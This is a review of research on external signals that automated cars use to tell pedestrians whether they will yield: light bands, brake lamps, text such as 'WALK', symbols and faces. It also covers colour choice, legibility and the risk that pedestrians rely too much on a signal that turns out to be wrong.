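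Eisele and Petzoldt measured the effect of a front brake lamp by showing 48 German residents online videos of a car on a one-lane street. Participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10 when each video stopped. The car approached at 30 or 50 km/h and either kept its speed or braked evenly from 55 or 32 m away. One group saw the car with a magenta lamp, and the researchers told them how it worked. The other group saw the same car without a lamp and did not know that such lamps existed.

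When the car braked, the group with the lamp was more willing to cross, but the approach speed mattered more. When the car started braking at 32 m and the video stopped with it 15 m away, the average rating at an approach speed of 50 km/h was 4.7 with the lamp and 3.3 without it. At 30 km/h, the average was 5.7 even without the lamp. Ratings also varied less from person to person in the group with the lamp, mostly at 30 km/h. More uniform reactions could help an automated vehicle predict what pedestrians will do.

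The lamp also acted as a signal when it was off. If the car kept its speed, people who knew about the lamp were less willing to cross than people who did not. With the car 30 m away and travelling at 30 km/h, for example, their average ratings were 5.6 and 6.6 respectively. However, this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the reported statistics appear to treat each person's two viewings of a video as coming from different people, which would make the result look firmer than it is.

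An earlier experiment by Petzoldt, Schleinitz and Banse (2018), which Eisele and Petzoldt describe, had similar results. A front brake lamp helped viewers notice deceleration much sooner. But when only some vehicles had the lamp, viewers were slower to notice the others braking than when no vehicle had one. They seem to have been waiting for the lamp. On a street, this caution would help people in front of a car that is not going to yield, but it would delay people in front of older cars that are yielding without a lamp. This problem could last for decades, because cars with the lamp would share the road with older cars.

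Evidence from real cars also suggests that a light works best alongside clear motion. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) reports a crosswalk field study in which an external signal was effective when the car also braked gently. The AVIP strip made people feel safer in a parking-garage trial that Rouchitsas and Alm review. Participants felt less safe in front of an automated car than in front of one with a human driver, but they felt equally safe when the automated car had the strip.

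*Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction* (2023) reports that pedestrians felt safer when an approaching vehicle had a light showing its acceleration, whether it was slowing or holding its speed. But a pedestrian gains little from feeling safer in front of a vehicle that is not slowing, unless the light also makes it clear that the vehicle will not stop.

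### Steady and moving lights

Many designs use a steady light for driving mode and a moving one for yielding. In *One Solution Fits all* (2022), Lau, Jipp and Oehl tested whether this works on vehicles of different sizes. Their 155 online participants encountered an automated car or bus in a shared space, a traffic-calmed area without clear rules of priority. The vehicle had no signal, a static light band or one of three dynamic bands.

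Participants felt safer with the car than with the bus, as earlier work on vehicle size would suggest. On both vehicles, they felt safer and had more positive feelings with a dynamic band than with a static one or none. The signals' effects did not differ significantly between the car and the bus. A manufacturer could therefore probably use the same light signals on both, but they would not remove the extra unease people feel in front of a bus.

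The static and dynamic bands differed in what they conveyed as well as in movement, so any advantage of the dynamic bands may not come from movement itself. Lau and colleagues build on a 2021 experiment by Wilbrink and colleagues, in which the static band showed only that the vehicle was driving itself. The dynamic bands also showed what the vehicle intended to do, whether it had detected the pedestrian, or both. People felt safer with each of the three dynamic bands than with the static one, and the three did not differ significantly. Lau and colleagues also cite Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), who found that participants preferred a signal showing the vehicle's intention to no signal, while showing what it had detected added no value for traffic flow.

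These results suggest that the added information matters more than the movement. They also suggest that an automation marker lamp, which shows only that the automated system is driving, cannot replace a yielding light. A pedestrian who knows that a computer is driving still has to judge whether the car will stop.

Xiao and colleagues separated the features of a moving light more carefully. They collected 66 lighting designs from cars produced between 2020 and 2025, along with 25 concept designs, and chose to vary the animation's pattern, the animation's speed and the size of the lit area. Forty students aged 18 to 25 watched videos of an automated car approaching head-on. Its lights either swept outwards from the middle of the bumper or blinked, and the car either kept its speed or slowed down. The students predicted whether it would yield.

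Of the three features, only animation speed had much effect on crossing decisions, though pattern and lit area attracted attention. According to the paper's highlights and discussion, faster loops deter people from crossing because they suggest that the car will not yield, but one sentence in the abstract reports the opposite effect. Deterrence fits better with the earlier work that Xiao and colleagues cite, in which people associated rapid changes of light with restlessness, and an automated bus pulsed its lights quickly when accelerating and slowly when braking. Until another experiment confirms the direction of the effect, designers have reason to avoid fast loops for signalling that a car will yield, but little reason to rely on them as a warning.

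The students' decisions depended on the light mainly when the car was holding its speed or was farther away. Once it was slowing down, they relied mostly on its motion. This is compatible with the finding by Dey and colleagues that a light helps while the car is slowing, because they tested whether a signal helps at all, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared animations with one another. A light can help people recognise that a car is stopping even if they do not care how it blinks. The result for cars at constant speed is more worrying, because a decorative animation could influence pedestrians' decisions in front of a car that is not going to yield.

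### Learning what the light means

The main weakness of a plain light is that its meaning is arbitrary, and some people do not recognise it as a message. De Winter and Dodou cite three studies in which people mistook light-based signals for sensors. Other people have been unsure whether a red lamp was meant as an instruction to them or as a sign of what the car would do. A pedestrian who mistakes a light band for a sensor learns nothing from it but can still judge the car by its motion, while one who takes the band to mean the opposite of what was intended is in more danger.

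In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, participants had to learn each signal from experience. They practised the button task without any signals and then met nine yielding cars with each type of signal. At the first of these cars, people felt safe for significantly less of the time with the brake lamps or the moving bar than with the word "WALK". By the ninth, that share of time had risen significantly for both lights. It did not change significantly for the text, which had worked from the start. It also did not improve when the cars had no signal, so people were learning what the lights meant and not just getting used to the task.

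Even then, many participants could not interpret the lights alone. After the experiment, the researchers showed them still pictures of each signal and asked whether they would feel safe to cross. For the yielding state, 18 of 28 said yes to the brake lamps and 17 to the moving bar, while three said no to each and the others were unsure. A still picture is a hard test for the bar because its meaning depends on movement. But the pictures also left out the car's braking, so the answers suggest that participants had been interpreting the light and the car's motion together during the experiment.

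Participants also learned quickly in a virtual-reality study by Avsar and colleagues (2021). Lau and colleagues report that 85% of them fully understood a light-based signal after two encounters. De Winter and Dodou list this work among studies of signals aimed at other drivers, so pedestrians may not learn at the same rate.

*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) compared a new signal, a slowly pulsing light band, with flashing headlights, which people already know. According to the summary in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), an external signal made pedestrians start crossing sooner, especially when it was the familiar flash and when the car was approaching at a lower speed with a smaller time gap. The effect of speed fits the pattern that Dey and colleagues found, since a light adds more when the car is not an obvious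 threat.

Headlights have the advantage of being on every car already, but drivers flash them for several reasons, including to warn someone to stay out of the way, so people may read a flash in a way that wasn't intended. A new light band avoids this problem, but people have to learn what it means.

Explaining the signal in advance should help pedestrians learn it faster. Eisele and Petzoldt gave their experimental group a written explanation of the brake lamp, an example video and three practice trials, and these participants used the lamp as intended. But no group saw the lamp without an explanation. The results therefore show how the lamp works for people who already understand it, and may overstate its effect in the first months after its introduction, when most pedestrians would have had no explanation.

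People also probably learn the signals faster in a laboratory than they would on a street. De Clercq and colleagues showed each signal in a single block, so participants saw the same design nine times within minutes. On a street, a pedestrian might wait days between encounters and see a different manufacturer's light each time. De Winter and Dodou also question whether people under stress or time pressure would use a meaning they had only recently learnt or return to what seemed intuitive. If the lights followed common rules, people would at least have only one set of states to learn.

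### Why so many lights are cyan

Designers usually choose cyan or turquoise for these lights because neither colour has an established meaning in traffic, as *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Red and green already have meanings in traffic, which would be ambiguous on a car. A green traffic light means that the person facing it may go, so a pedestrian could read a green lamp on a car as "you may go", but the lamp could also mean that the car itself is going. A red lamp could mean that the pedestrian should stop or, like the car's rear brake lights, that the car is stopping.

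De Clercq and colleagues may have run into this ambiguity. Their brake lamps were green while the car kept its speed, because respondents in an earlier survey had associated green with a moving vehicle. When participants later saw a still picture of the car with the green lamps, seven of 28 said they would feel safe to cross, compared with four for the moving bar in its non-yielding state and one for "DON'T WALK". The researchers accept that their colours may have been confusing. Other designers of front brake lamps have proposed red, blue and green. Petzoldt and colleagues, by contrast, chose green to suggest that crossing might be possible.

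Cyan also carries some of these associations. It lies between green and blue, and de Winter and Dodou cite several studies showing that people can confuse it with green, depending on the exact shade. A pedestrian who does so may take a message about the vehicle as permission to cross. Xiao and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier experiments that people tend to read cyan as suggesting that they may cross and red as suggesting that they should not. This reading of cyan does little harm if the light signals yielding and the car really is stopping, but it could be dangerous if the light stays on whenever the car drives itself, including when it is not going to stop.

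A bluer shade would be easier to tell from green, but it could resemble the blue lights of emergency vehicles. Eisele and Petzoldt used magenta, which is easy to see and unusual in German traffic. De Winter and Dodou consider it unclear whether cyan, yellow, orange or purple is best. Lighting law restricts the options further. Pedestrians have no prior association with a neutral colour, so they must learn its meaning from the vehicle's behaviour or from an explanation.

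## Do words, symbols and faces work better than plain lights?

Words should work better than plain lights the first time someone sees them, because readers need no training, and several large online studies have found that they do. It is less clear how much of this advantage remains after practice, at a distance or on a busy street.

### Words and lights at first sight

For the first of two online surveys in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) collected 28 images, videos and patent drawings of signals that companies had proposed, and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how clear the car's instructions were. After removing careless answers, they had 1,466 respondents from 72 countries. Signals with text generally scored highest, and those based on lights scored relatively low. But the best pictures were rated almost as clear as the best words. A zebra crossing projected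 onto the road averaged 4.33, and a car displaying "go ahead" averaged 4.43. Respondents used the word "sensor" in 1,591 of about 41,000 descriptions, mostly for signals without text.

These concepts were hard to compare fairly because the researchers used the companies' own publicity material. Some videos showed a car stopping for a pedestrian, while some patent drawings showed only a vehicle with a sign on its door. The second survey therefore used one photograph of an approaching car and changed only the display on its bumper. The display was green, white or red and showed either one of four messages or no text. The table gives the share of 1,319 respondents who said they would feel safe to cross.

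| Display | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WALK" | 85.6% | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| "WILL STOP" | 69.5% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
| No text | 24.7% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| "DON'T WALK" | 20.4% | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| "WON'T STOP" | 19.1% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

Adding "WALK" to a green display raised the share by 61 percentage points. Colour had less influence. Changing the display from red to green added 22 points when it read "WALK" and only 5 when it had no text. About a quarter of respondents were unsure what to do when there was no text, and one asked "for whom is red?" Respondents judged the displays from a photograph, without seeing the vehicle move, so the survey measured what each display conveys on its own. On a street, people would also see the vehicle braking, which would give them much of the information missing from a display without text.

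*How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues, 2021) used videos to test displays on moving cars. Each of the 1,434 participants watched about 40 of 276 videos in which a driverless car approached at 50 km/h, and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The display was red, green or cyan, was on the bumper, windscreen or roof, and came on when the car was 50 or 35 m away. Cars that yielded started braking at 35 m.

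When the car yielded, participants felt safest with "WALK", followed by "WILL STOP" and then a plain bar of light. The order was the same in each of the four countries with the most participants. When the car did not yield, a red bar worked as well as red text, and neither differed much from a display that stayed off. Words therefore seem more useful for telling people that a car will let them cross than for telling them to wait, since a car that keeps its speed is already a clear warning.

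Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that a coloured light bar is not effective without explanation or training. That is a little too strong, because people felt safer with a green or cyan bar than with a display that stayed off. The bar was also simpler than most proposed light bands, since it switched on and then did not change, and nobody had told participants what it meant.

Two results from the same experiment apply to plain lights. A signal on the windscreen was less effective than one on the bumper or roof, probably because the slope of the glass made it harder to see. Participants also felt as safe with cyan as with green, which supports the worry that cyan is not neutral. However, the cyan tested was a greenish aquamarine, and people in an earlier survey considered a purer cyan neutral.

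De Clercq and colleagues found that text loses much of its advantage with practice. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Eisma and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between static text and a flashing signal. But people had to look at the text for longer, which on a street would leave them less time to watch other traffic.

Rouchitsas and Alm describe two early trials with real vehicles that show a similar contrast at first encounters. In a parking area, passers-by could not intuitively understand a light display on a car's roof, and most felt safer with a manually driven car whether or not the automated one had the display. Another team tested a vehicle at a crosswalk without traffic lights, using cardboard signs reading "Please go" or "Stop", matching icons and traffic-light sounds. Pedestrians were more confident about crossing with the "go" signals,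 and more hesitant with the "stop" signals, than when the vehicle had no signals. However, the trials had different settings and measures, and the signs came with icons and sounds, so the difference may not be due to the words.

### Symbols

Symbols can work across languages, but some are much easier to understand than others. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians' Perspective*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022) analysed valid answers from 85 of the 90 people they recruited. Participants watched animations of a car slowing from 30 km/h to a stop at a zebra crossing. The car had one of six types of signal, each with a green version for "cross" and a red version for "do not cross".

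Text averaged 4.09 on a five-point scale, and adding a symbol did not raise the average (3.86). Ratings were lower for symbols alone (3.05), a traffic-light design (2.99), moving arrows (2.65) and a tick or cross (2.51), and these four did not differ significantly. Guo and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to work out whether arrows, ticks and traffic lights referred to them or to the car.

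These ratings cover clarity, confidence and user experience, so they do not show who would have crossed sooner. Symbols ranked below text in Guo and colleagues' results, but the study did not include a plain light band or a car without a signal, so it does not show whether symbols are better than lights.

The largest time saving for a symbol comes from the videos by Lyu and colleagues. When the car began to brake, cyan icons of a walking pedestrian appeared on its grille. Participants decided to cross after an average of 7.5 seconds, compared with about 8.6 seconds for each of the four versions of the car that had no signal. They also set off when the car was an average of 9.7 m away, compared with 6.2 to 7.1 m without a signal.

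That saving of 1.1 seconds is large compared with the time it takes to cross a single lane. But decision times varied a great deal for other reasons, and the car's appearance explained only about 7% of the variation (partial η² = 0.066). The icons also raised the average clarity rating from between 7.1 and 7.5 without a signal to 8.7 out of 9. All four comparison cars lacked a signal, so the experiment shows only that walking figures work better than no signal. A plain light that came on at the same moment might have saved just as much time.

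Lyu and colleagues used a different symbol, a flashing icon of an automated vehicle, when the car was not going to yield. Participants rated this car as clearer than the others (an average of 7.4 compared with 5.8), but their decision times did not differ significantly. Slightly more of them crossed in front of it. A high clarity rating therefore does not prove that people understood a symbol as its designers intended.

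Older research on signs helps explain why results for symbols differ so much. According to the review by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, people can read icons on traffic signs from farther away than text, but first-time users take longer to interpret unfamiliar icons and make more mistakes. Concrete, familiar pictures work best. A zebra crossing and a walking figure already have a meaning on the street, but a tick on a car's bumper could mean either that the pedestrian may cross or that the car's system is working.

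### Eyes, smiles and other human-like signals

Eyes and smiles imitate a driver's eye contact or friendly gesture, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2019 survey of company concepts, the clearest of the 28 examples was a video of a car that displayed "go ahead" while its headlights turned into animated eyes. Human-like signals without text had middling or low scores. A video of Jaguar Land Rover's eyes came 12th and one of Semcon's smile came 14th, while still images of the same two designs came 19th and 20th.

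The first car probably scored well more because of its words than its eyes, since "go ahead" also scored well without the eyes. The front lights on Jaguar Land Rover's design changed from green to red as the car stopped for the pedestrian, to show what the car was doing. But Bazilinskyy and colleagues found in their second survey that people felt less safe to cross when a display was red. The lights may therefore have contradicted the eyes, so we can't tell from the score how clear the eyes would be on their own.

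Experiments on eyes and faces have also had mixed results. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car that made eye contact with pedestrians. The eyes made people feel safer and cut their decision time from 2.32 to 2.03 seconds. In a parking-garage experiment that Rouchitsas and Alm review, an animated face turned towards the pedestrian to acknowledge them, and the pedestrian's phone then vibrated to convey the vehicle's intention. Participants rated this the least effective of four designs. The highest-rated design used lights on the road surface and a speaker that said "I see you" and "stopping". Because the face and the phone were tested together, the ratings don't show the effect of the face alone, and people might have objected mainly to having to carry a phone to understand a car.

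A smile did about as well as lights and text in the virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues. As with a plain light, though, pedestrians have to infer that the car will stop for them. Facial expressions would also be hard to extend to other messages, since a frown could mean that the car is about to drive off, has not seen the pedestrian or has a fault.

Research on other machines suggests that looking human does not necessarily help a machine influence people's decisions. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which people found computer interfaces with a face or voice more sociable and credible than plain text, but the text influenced their decisions most. In a 2012 study with older people, eye contact was the least noticeable of several ways for a robot to get their attention, and they responded to it most slowly. If human-like signals work the same way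 on vehicles, they may be better at making people comfortable than at telling them when to cross.

### Whether extra information helps

A richer design can add information to a plain light without replacing it. *Distance-Dependent EHMIs for the Interaction Between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Dey, Holländer and colleagues, 2020) builds on evidence that pedestrians look at the bumper of a distant car and move their gaze to the windscreen as it gets closer. In all the designs, a turquoise bar on the bumper began to pulse at 60 m to show that the car would yield. Two of them added a windscreen display that came on at 25 m. One, the detection display, lit up the part of the windscreen that corresponded to the pedestrian's position, and the lit patch moved as the car approached. The other, the progress bar, grew outwards from the centre and filled the windscreen when the car had stopped.

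The submitted draft of *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* reports results for 24 people who watched videos of a car that approached at 50 km/h, braked from 45 m and stopped 5 m away. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how willing they were to cross. Willingness was higher with each of the three signals than with no signal. With the detection display, it was also significantly higher than with the bumper light alone from about 5.5 to 1.5 seconds before the car stopped. With the progress bar, it was higher than with the light alone only during the last second.

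Participants ranked both additions above the bumper light alone, and were almost evenly split between the progress bar (13 people) and the detection display (12). They rated both as more dependable, stimulating and novel than the light alone, but not as significantly clearer or more efficient. One participant said the light alone added confusion because it did not show who the car was stopping for. Others doubted that the detection display was tracking them and thought it would be harder to interpret on a busy street.

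Dey and colleagues explained every signal in advance and always showed the car without a signal first, so some of the improvement over no signal may have come from practice. They randomized the order of the three signals, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. However, each video showed one car and one pedestrian, the setting that best suits a detection display.

In some of these videos, the car slowed from 50 to 20 km/h and then kept going. Without a signal, participants became more willing to cross as the car slowed, then abruptly changed their minds. When the plain bumper light stayed steady, which they knew meant the car was not yielding, their willingness stayed low. So even without the extra displays, a light with only two states can keep people from mistaking slowing for yielding, if they have learnt both states.

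Another experiment found no benefit from combining two kinds of information. In *Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (2021), 62 people in virtual reality encountered cars approaching at 30 km/h. This is probably the experiment by Wilbrink and colleagues, which compared a steady light band showing the driving mode with animated bands that also showed the car's intention, its detection of the person, or both.

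Participants decided to cross after an average of 10.26 seconds with an animated band, 10.85 seconds with the steady band and 10.89 seconds with no band. Their certainty averaged 4.6 out of 5 with an animated band and about 4.1 otherwise. Both effects were large by the usual measures (partial η² = 0.27 and 0.30), but the three animated bands did not differ significantly from one another in decision time or certainty. People found the band that showed intention more pleasant than the one that showed detection.

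Much of the 0.6-second gain in decision time may have come from the animation's earlier start. It began when the car was 26.3 m away, 5.3 m before braking started. At 30 km/h, a car covers 5.3 m in 0.64 seconds, so the head start was about as long as the gain. Because the steady band gave no such notice, the comparison cannot show whether people responded to the additional information or only to an earlier signal.

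The two experiments may disagree about detection because they displayed it differently. In the study by Dey and colleagues, the tracking light on the windscreen was separate from the yielding signal and pointed at a particular person. The virtual-reality experiment used a single light band, so participants had to take two meanings from one animation. It also compared separate groups of about 20 people, which makes small differences hard to find. Extra information seems most likely to help if it shows people something the plain light doesn't, such as who the car is yielding to, and if they can tell it apart from the main signal.

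Adding sound to a visual signal has also had inconsistent results. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found the combination most effective, and a more recent video experiment in which light and sound together were not significantly better than one alone. In a 2023 study by Bindschädel and colleagues, sound alone helped pedestrians as much as a visual signal did. Sound may therefore help people who are not looking at the vehicle more than it helps those who are.

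### The dispute over instructions

In the 2019 photographs, 16 percentage points more people felt safe to cross with a green "WALK" than with a green "WILL STOP". In *External human-machine interfaces: Effects of message perspective*, Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) tested this difference more directly with 103 engineering students. Each student saw a photograph of a car with a message on its bumper and answered yes or no to "I can cross" as quickly as possible. Afterwards, the students rated the clarity of each message from 0 to 10.

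| Message | Type | Clarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| "DON'T WALK" | Instruction | 9.1 |
| "WALK" | Instruction | 8.7 |
| "DRIVING" | Vehicle-centred | 7.6 |
| "BRAKING" | Vehicle-centred | 7.2 |
| "GO" | Could be either | 6.7 |
| "STOP" | Could be either | 5.8 |

The students responded fastest to the instructions and agreed most about what they meant. They responded slowest to "BRAKING" and "STOP". Most of them thought "GO" and "STOP" were addressed to them, although in an earlier online survey most people had taken a red "STOP" to mean that the car was stopping. In some trials the students also had to remember up to five digits, which the researchers expected to make vehicle-centred messages harder to interpret. Remembering the digits hardly affected their decisions, and they answered faster, possibly so that they could enter the digits before forgetting them.

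The effort of taking the vehicle's perspective may explain part of this difference. But "DRIVING" produced faster and more uniform answers than "BRAKING", even though both are vehicle-centred. Eisma and colleagues point out that a car can brake for any reason, so "BRAKING" is ambiguous even to someone who easily takes the car's perspective. The photographs added to the ambiguity because students could not see whether the car was slowing down. Poor wording and the lack of motion may therefore explain some of the disadvantage of vehicle-centred messages. They do not explain all of it, because people in the 2021 videos could see the car braking and still felt safer with "WALK" than with "WILL STOP".

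Despite these results, most guidance is against instructions. Eisma and colleagues cite sources, including a 2018 ISO document, that recommend signals give only information about the vehicle. Volvo has taken the same position, saying it is important "that we do not instruct others what to do next".

The objections are mostly about what happens after people understand the message. An instruction could reach the wrong pedestrian or fail to account for a second vehicle, and the manufacturer could be legally responsible if someone follows it and is hurt. A test with one person, one car and nothing else on the road cannot measure any of these risks, which may even be greater because people obey "WALK" so quickly.

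Supporters of instructions can reasonably reply that pedestrians already receive them from the green walking figure at junctions and from drivers who wave people across. Eisma and colleagues mention both examples. Hardly anyone concludes from either that instructions have no place in traffic.

An automated car's "WALK" message differs from a pedestrian traffic light, however, because the car controls only itself. When pedestrians get a green figure at a junction, the traffic that would cross their path normally gets a red light. The car's message is more like a driver's wave, which also isn't a reliable guide to what traffic in the next lane will do. An instruction to walk would be easier to defend on a narrow one-lane street, where only the car giving it could hit the pedestrian.

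Eisma and colleagues accept much of this and suggest that vehicles should perhaps not display "WALK". They propose "SAFE TO CROSS" instead, if the car's sensors confirm that crossing is safe. This wording addresses the problem of other traffic, but it is a much stronger promise. The car would have to detect every approaching vehicle and cyclist and predict what each would do, and the manufacturer would be vouching for the behaviour of road users it does not control.

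Replacing the words with symbols raises the same dispute. The two most successful symbols in these studies, the walking figure and the projected zebra crossing, both tell pedestrians that they may cross. A manufacturer that rejects "WALK" because of liability, or because people it isn't meant for may read it, has the same reasons to reject a green walking figure. That leaves vehicle-centred text such as "WILL STOP", which people understand less readily than an instruction but better than an unexplained light.

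### How large the letters need to be

Text can only help if pedestrians can read it in time. The required letter height is roughly the viewing distance multiplied by the angle, in radians, that the letter must take up in the viewer's vision. If that angle is 20 arcminutes (a third of a degree, or 0.0058 radians), the letter has to be about 20 cm high at 35 m and 29 cm at 50 m.

Twenty arcminutes is a rule of thumb for comfortable reading on screens, not a limit specific to vehicles. On the line of the standard eye chart that defines normal vision (20/20, or 6/6 in metric units), each letter is 5 arcminutes high. Letters of 20 arcminutes are therefore four times as high as the smallest that a person with normal vision can make out. This margin helps people with weaker eyesight and anyone who gets only a quick glance at a moving car in rain or glare.

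The table also gives the width of "DON'T WALK" on one line, assuming that each of its ten characters, including the space, is three-quarters as wide as it is high.

| Distance | Smallest readable letter (5 arcminutes) | Comfortable letter (20 arcminutes) | Width of "DON'T WALK" at the comfortable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.5 cm | 6 cm | 0.4 m |
| 20 m | 3 cm | 12 cm | 0.9 m |
| 35 m | 5 cm | 20 cm | 1.5 m |
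| 50 m | 7 cm | 29 cm | 2.2 m |

A car is about 1.8 m wide, so the message would not fit on one line at the size needed for comfortable reading at 50 m. Drive.ai's longer message, "Waiting for You to Cross", would be about 3.7 m wide at the size needed for 35 m and would need at least two or three lines.

Letters 10 cm high would fit on most bumpers, and people could read them comfortably from about 17 m. In ideal conditions, a person with normal vision could make them out from almost 70 m. The car in the earlier example, which starts braking 35 m away, is about 17 m away after 1.6 seconds, when it has slowed from 50 to about 30 km/h. A designer who wants everyone to be able to read the message before the car brakes therefore cannot count on text of this size.

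The 2021 videos partly support this concern. A green or cyan "WALK" on a yielding car was more effective when it came on at 35 m than at 50 m. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that people could see the distant text but could not tell whether it read "WALK" or "DON'T WALK", and that they were less likely to notice it appear. But a red bar made people feel less safe if it came on at 50 m, so they evidently noticed its colour from there. The videos were only 1280 by 720 pixels, so distant text was probably harder to read than on a real car.

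Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose combining a light bar that people can see from far away with text that gives the message. This would use each form at the distance where it works best, much as Dey and colleagues did with the bumper light and windscreen display. Symbols are another option. *How much space is required?* (2020) tested text and symbols with 30 participants and found that text had to be larger to be legible from the same distance.

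Larger letters do not help someone who cannot read the language. In the 2019 survey of company concepts, Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that people from English-speaking countries rated text as clearer than people from other countries did, though both groups rated it as the clearest type of signal. That ranking may be too favourable to text, because the respondents had chosen to take a survey that asked them to describe English messages in their own words, and the researchers excluded those who repeatedly answered in characters outside the basic Latin set. The instructions for the 2021 experiment were also entirely in English. Adults who read no English had little chance of taking part in either study, and neither included children, who may misunderstand text even in their own language. Text in the local language would serve most residents, but tourists and residents who cannot read it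 would still depend on a symbol, a light or the car's braking.

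## When does a signal lead people to step out unsafely?

People who understand an external signal can start crossing before they can tell from the vehicle's motion that it will stop. If the signal is wrong, they may step out in front of a vehicle that will not stop, and overreliance on the signal makes this more likely. A correct signal from one vehicle can also mislead someone about a car in a second lane, a situation that *Are eHMIs always helpful?* investigates.

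### How overreliance develops

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a signal too little gain nothing from it, and too much trust leads to overreliance.

Suppose a pedestrian meets the same automated car every morning. At first, they watch both its light and its braking. They see the light at once, but they need a second or more to be sure that the car is slowing down. Each time the car does slow down after the light comes on, the extra checking seems unnecessary, so they set off a little earlier. Eventually they set off as soon as the light comes on. If the car then keeps its speed one morning despite the light, they will already be in the road when they notice.

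Several experiments have found that trust in a signal grows with repeated exposure. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study in which trust rose steadily over three weeks. The evidence that people also check the vehicle's motion less is more indirect, because researchers have mostly inferred it from when people step out. High trust may not require repeated exposure, since participants in a study by Holländer and colleagues trusted the display highly from the first trial.

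### A light band that gave two false signals

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tests overreliance most directly. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 took part in a University of Leeds simulator that projects a street around participants and lets them walk freely across it. In each of 50 trials, one automated car came round a corner at 48 km/h on a single-lane road 4.2 m wide. Some cars kept their speed, while the others started to brake 33 or 43 m away and stopped 3 m short of the participant.

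A bright white light band pulsed on 75% of the yielding cars and stayed off on the rest and on every car that did not yield. The researchers told participants in advance that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that a car with an unlit band might or might not yield. The band came on one second before braking began for one group and one second after for the other.

After 36 trials, in which participants had seen 18 correct signals, the band came on when the car was 38 m away but the car did not slow down. This happened again in trial 50, after six more correct signals. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, which left 53. The table shows how many of them were on the road when the car passed.

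| Trial | Early-signal group | Late-signal group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 of 28 (36%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Second false signal | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 53 (9%) |

Before the first false signal, each participant had met 12 cars that kept their speed with the band off. Only four participants were on the road when one of these cars passed. The light therefore seems to have caused most of the unsafe steps.

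The car did not hit all of these 19 people. If it was in the middle of the road, it left about 1.1 m free on each side. Kaleefathullah and colleagues report that the car struck some participants who were more than 1 m into the road, but they do not say how many. Other participants started walking, noticed that the car was not slowing and stepped back, so more than 19 people may have initially followed the signal.

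The participants had very little time to correct the mistake. A car at 48 km/h covers 38 m in 2.8 seconds, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 3 seconds to cross a road 4.2 m wide. Even a person who set off the moment the light came on would have been on the road when the car arrived.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell to about 2 in the trials with false signals, and average perceived risk rose to about 8. Both moved quickly back toward their earlier levels in the next trials, but trust stayed somewhat lower than before in the early-signal group. After a single false signal, people in both groups were more cautious and stepped out later than before, but they did not start to ignore the light.

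Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected early signals to cause more overreliance, because people would get used to crossing before the car braked. They found no such difference at the first false signal, and at the second they found more overreliance with late signals (p = 0.019). They suggest that people in the early-signal group learnt to wait and check that the car was braking, whereas the late signal left too little time to do so.

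However, the false signal came on at 38 m for everyone. On yielding cars, the early-signal group was used to seeing the signal at about 46 or 56 m, and the late-signal group at about 21 or 31 m. The false signal was therefore unusually late for the early-signal group and unusually early for the late-signal group, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about timing.

In the 2021 experiment by Dey and colleagues, people relied on the car's motion when the signal contradicted it. Almost two-thirds of the participants in Leeds also stayed off the road. The two results are compatible if most people follow the motion and a large minority follows the light.

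The 36% figure is not a prediction for real streets, because participants could not be hurt, everything they had been told and shown suggested that the light was reliable, and the simulator had no sound.

### When the car slows for something else

A signal can mislead people even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal that it is yielding to another pedestrian farther down the road. Lee and colleagues tested a similar ambiguity in a 2024 experiment, in which a car slowed either for the participant or for traffic lights ahead.

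Thirty people wore virtual-reality headsets and stood beside a single-lane road, with a queue at a red light 34 m to their left. One car drove past to join the queue, and participants could cross before a second car arrived. The second car was 40 m away when the first had passed, and always began to brake then. In 24 of the 30 trials with each type of signal, it stopped 3 m short of the participant. In the other six, it braked more gently and drove on to the queue.

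The second car either had no signal, slowly pulsed a cyan light band or flashed its headlights three times. Both signals came on as the car began to brake, whatever it was braking for. Lee and colleagues did not explain either signal. They excluded one participant who was hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which the car did not yield.

Many participants crossed as soon as the first car had passed, before they could learn much from the signal. Others waited until the second car had almost stopped. The signals mattered most in between, when the second car was 6 to 39 m away. The table shows the percentage of trials in which participants crossed during this stage.

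| Signal | Car yielding to the participant | Car slowing for the traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

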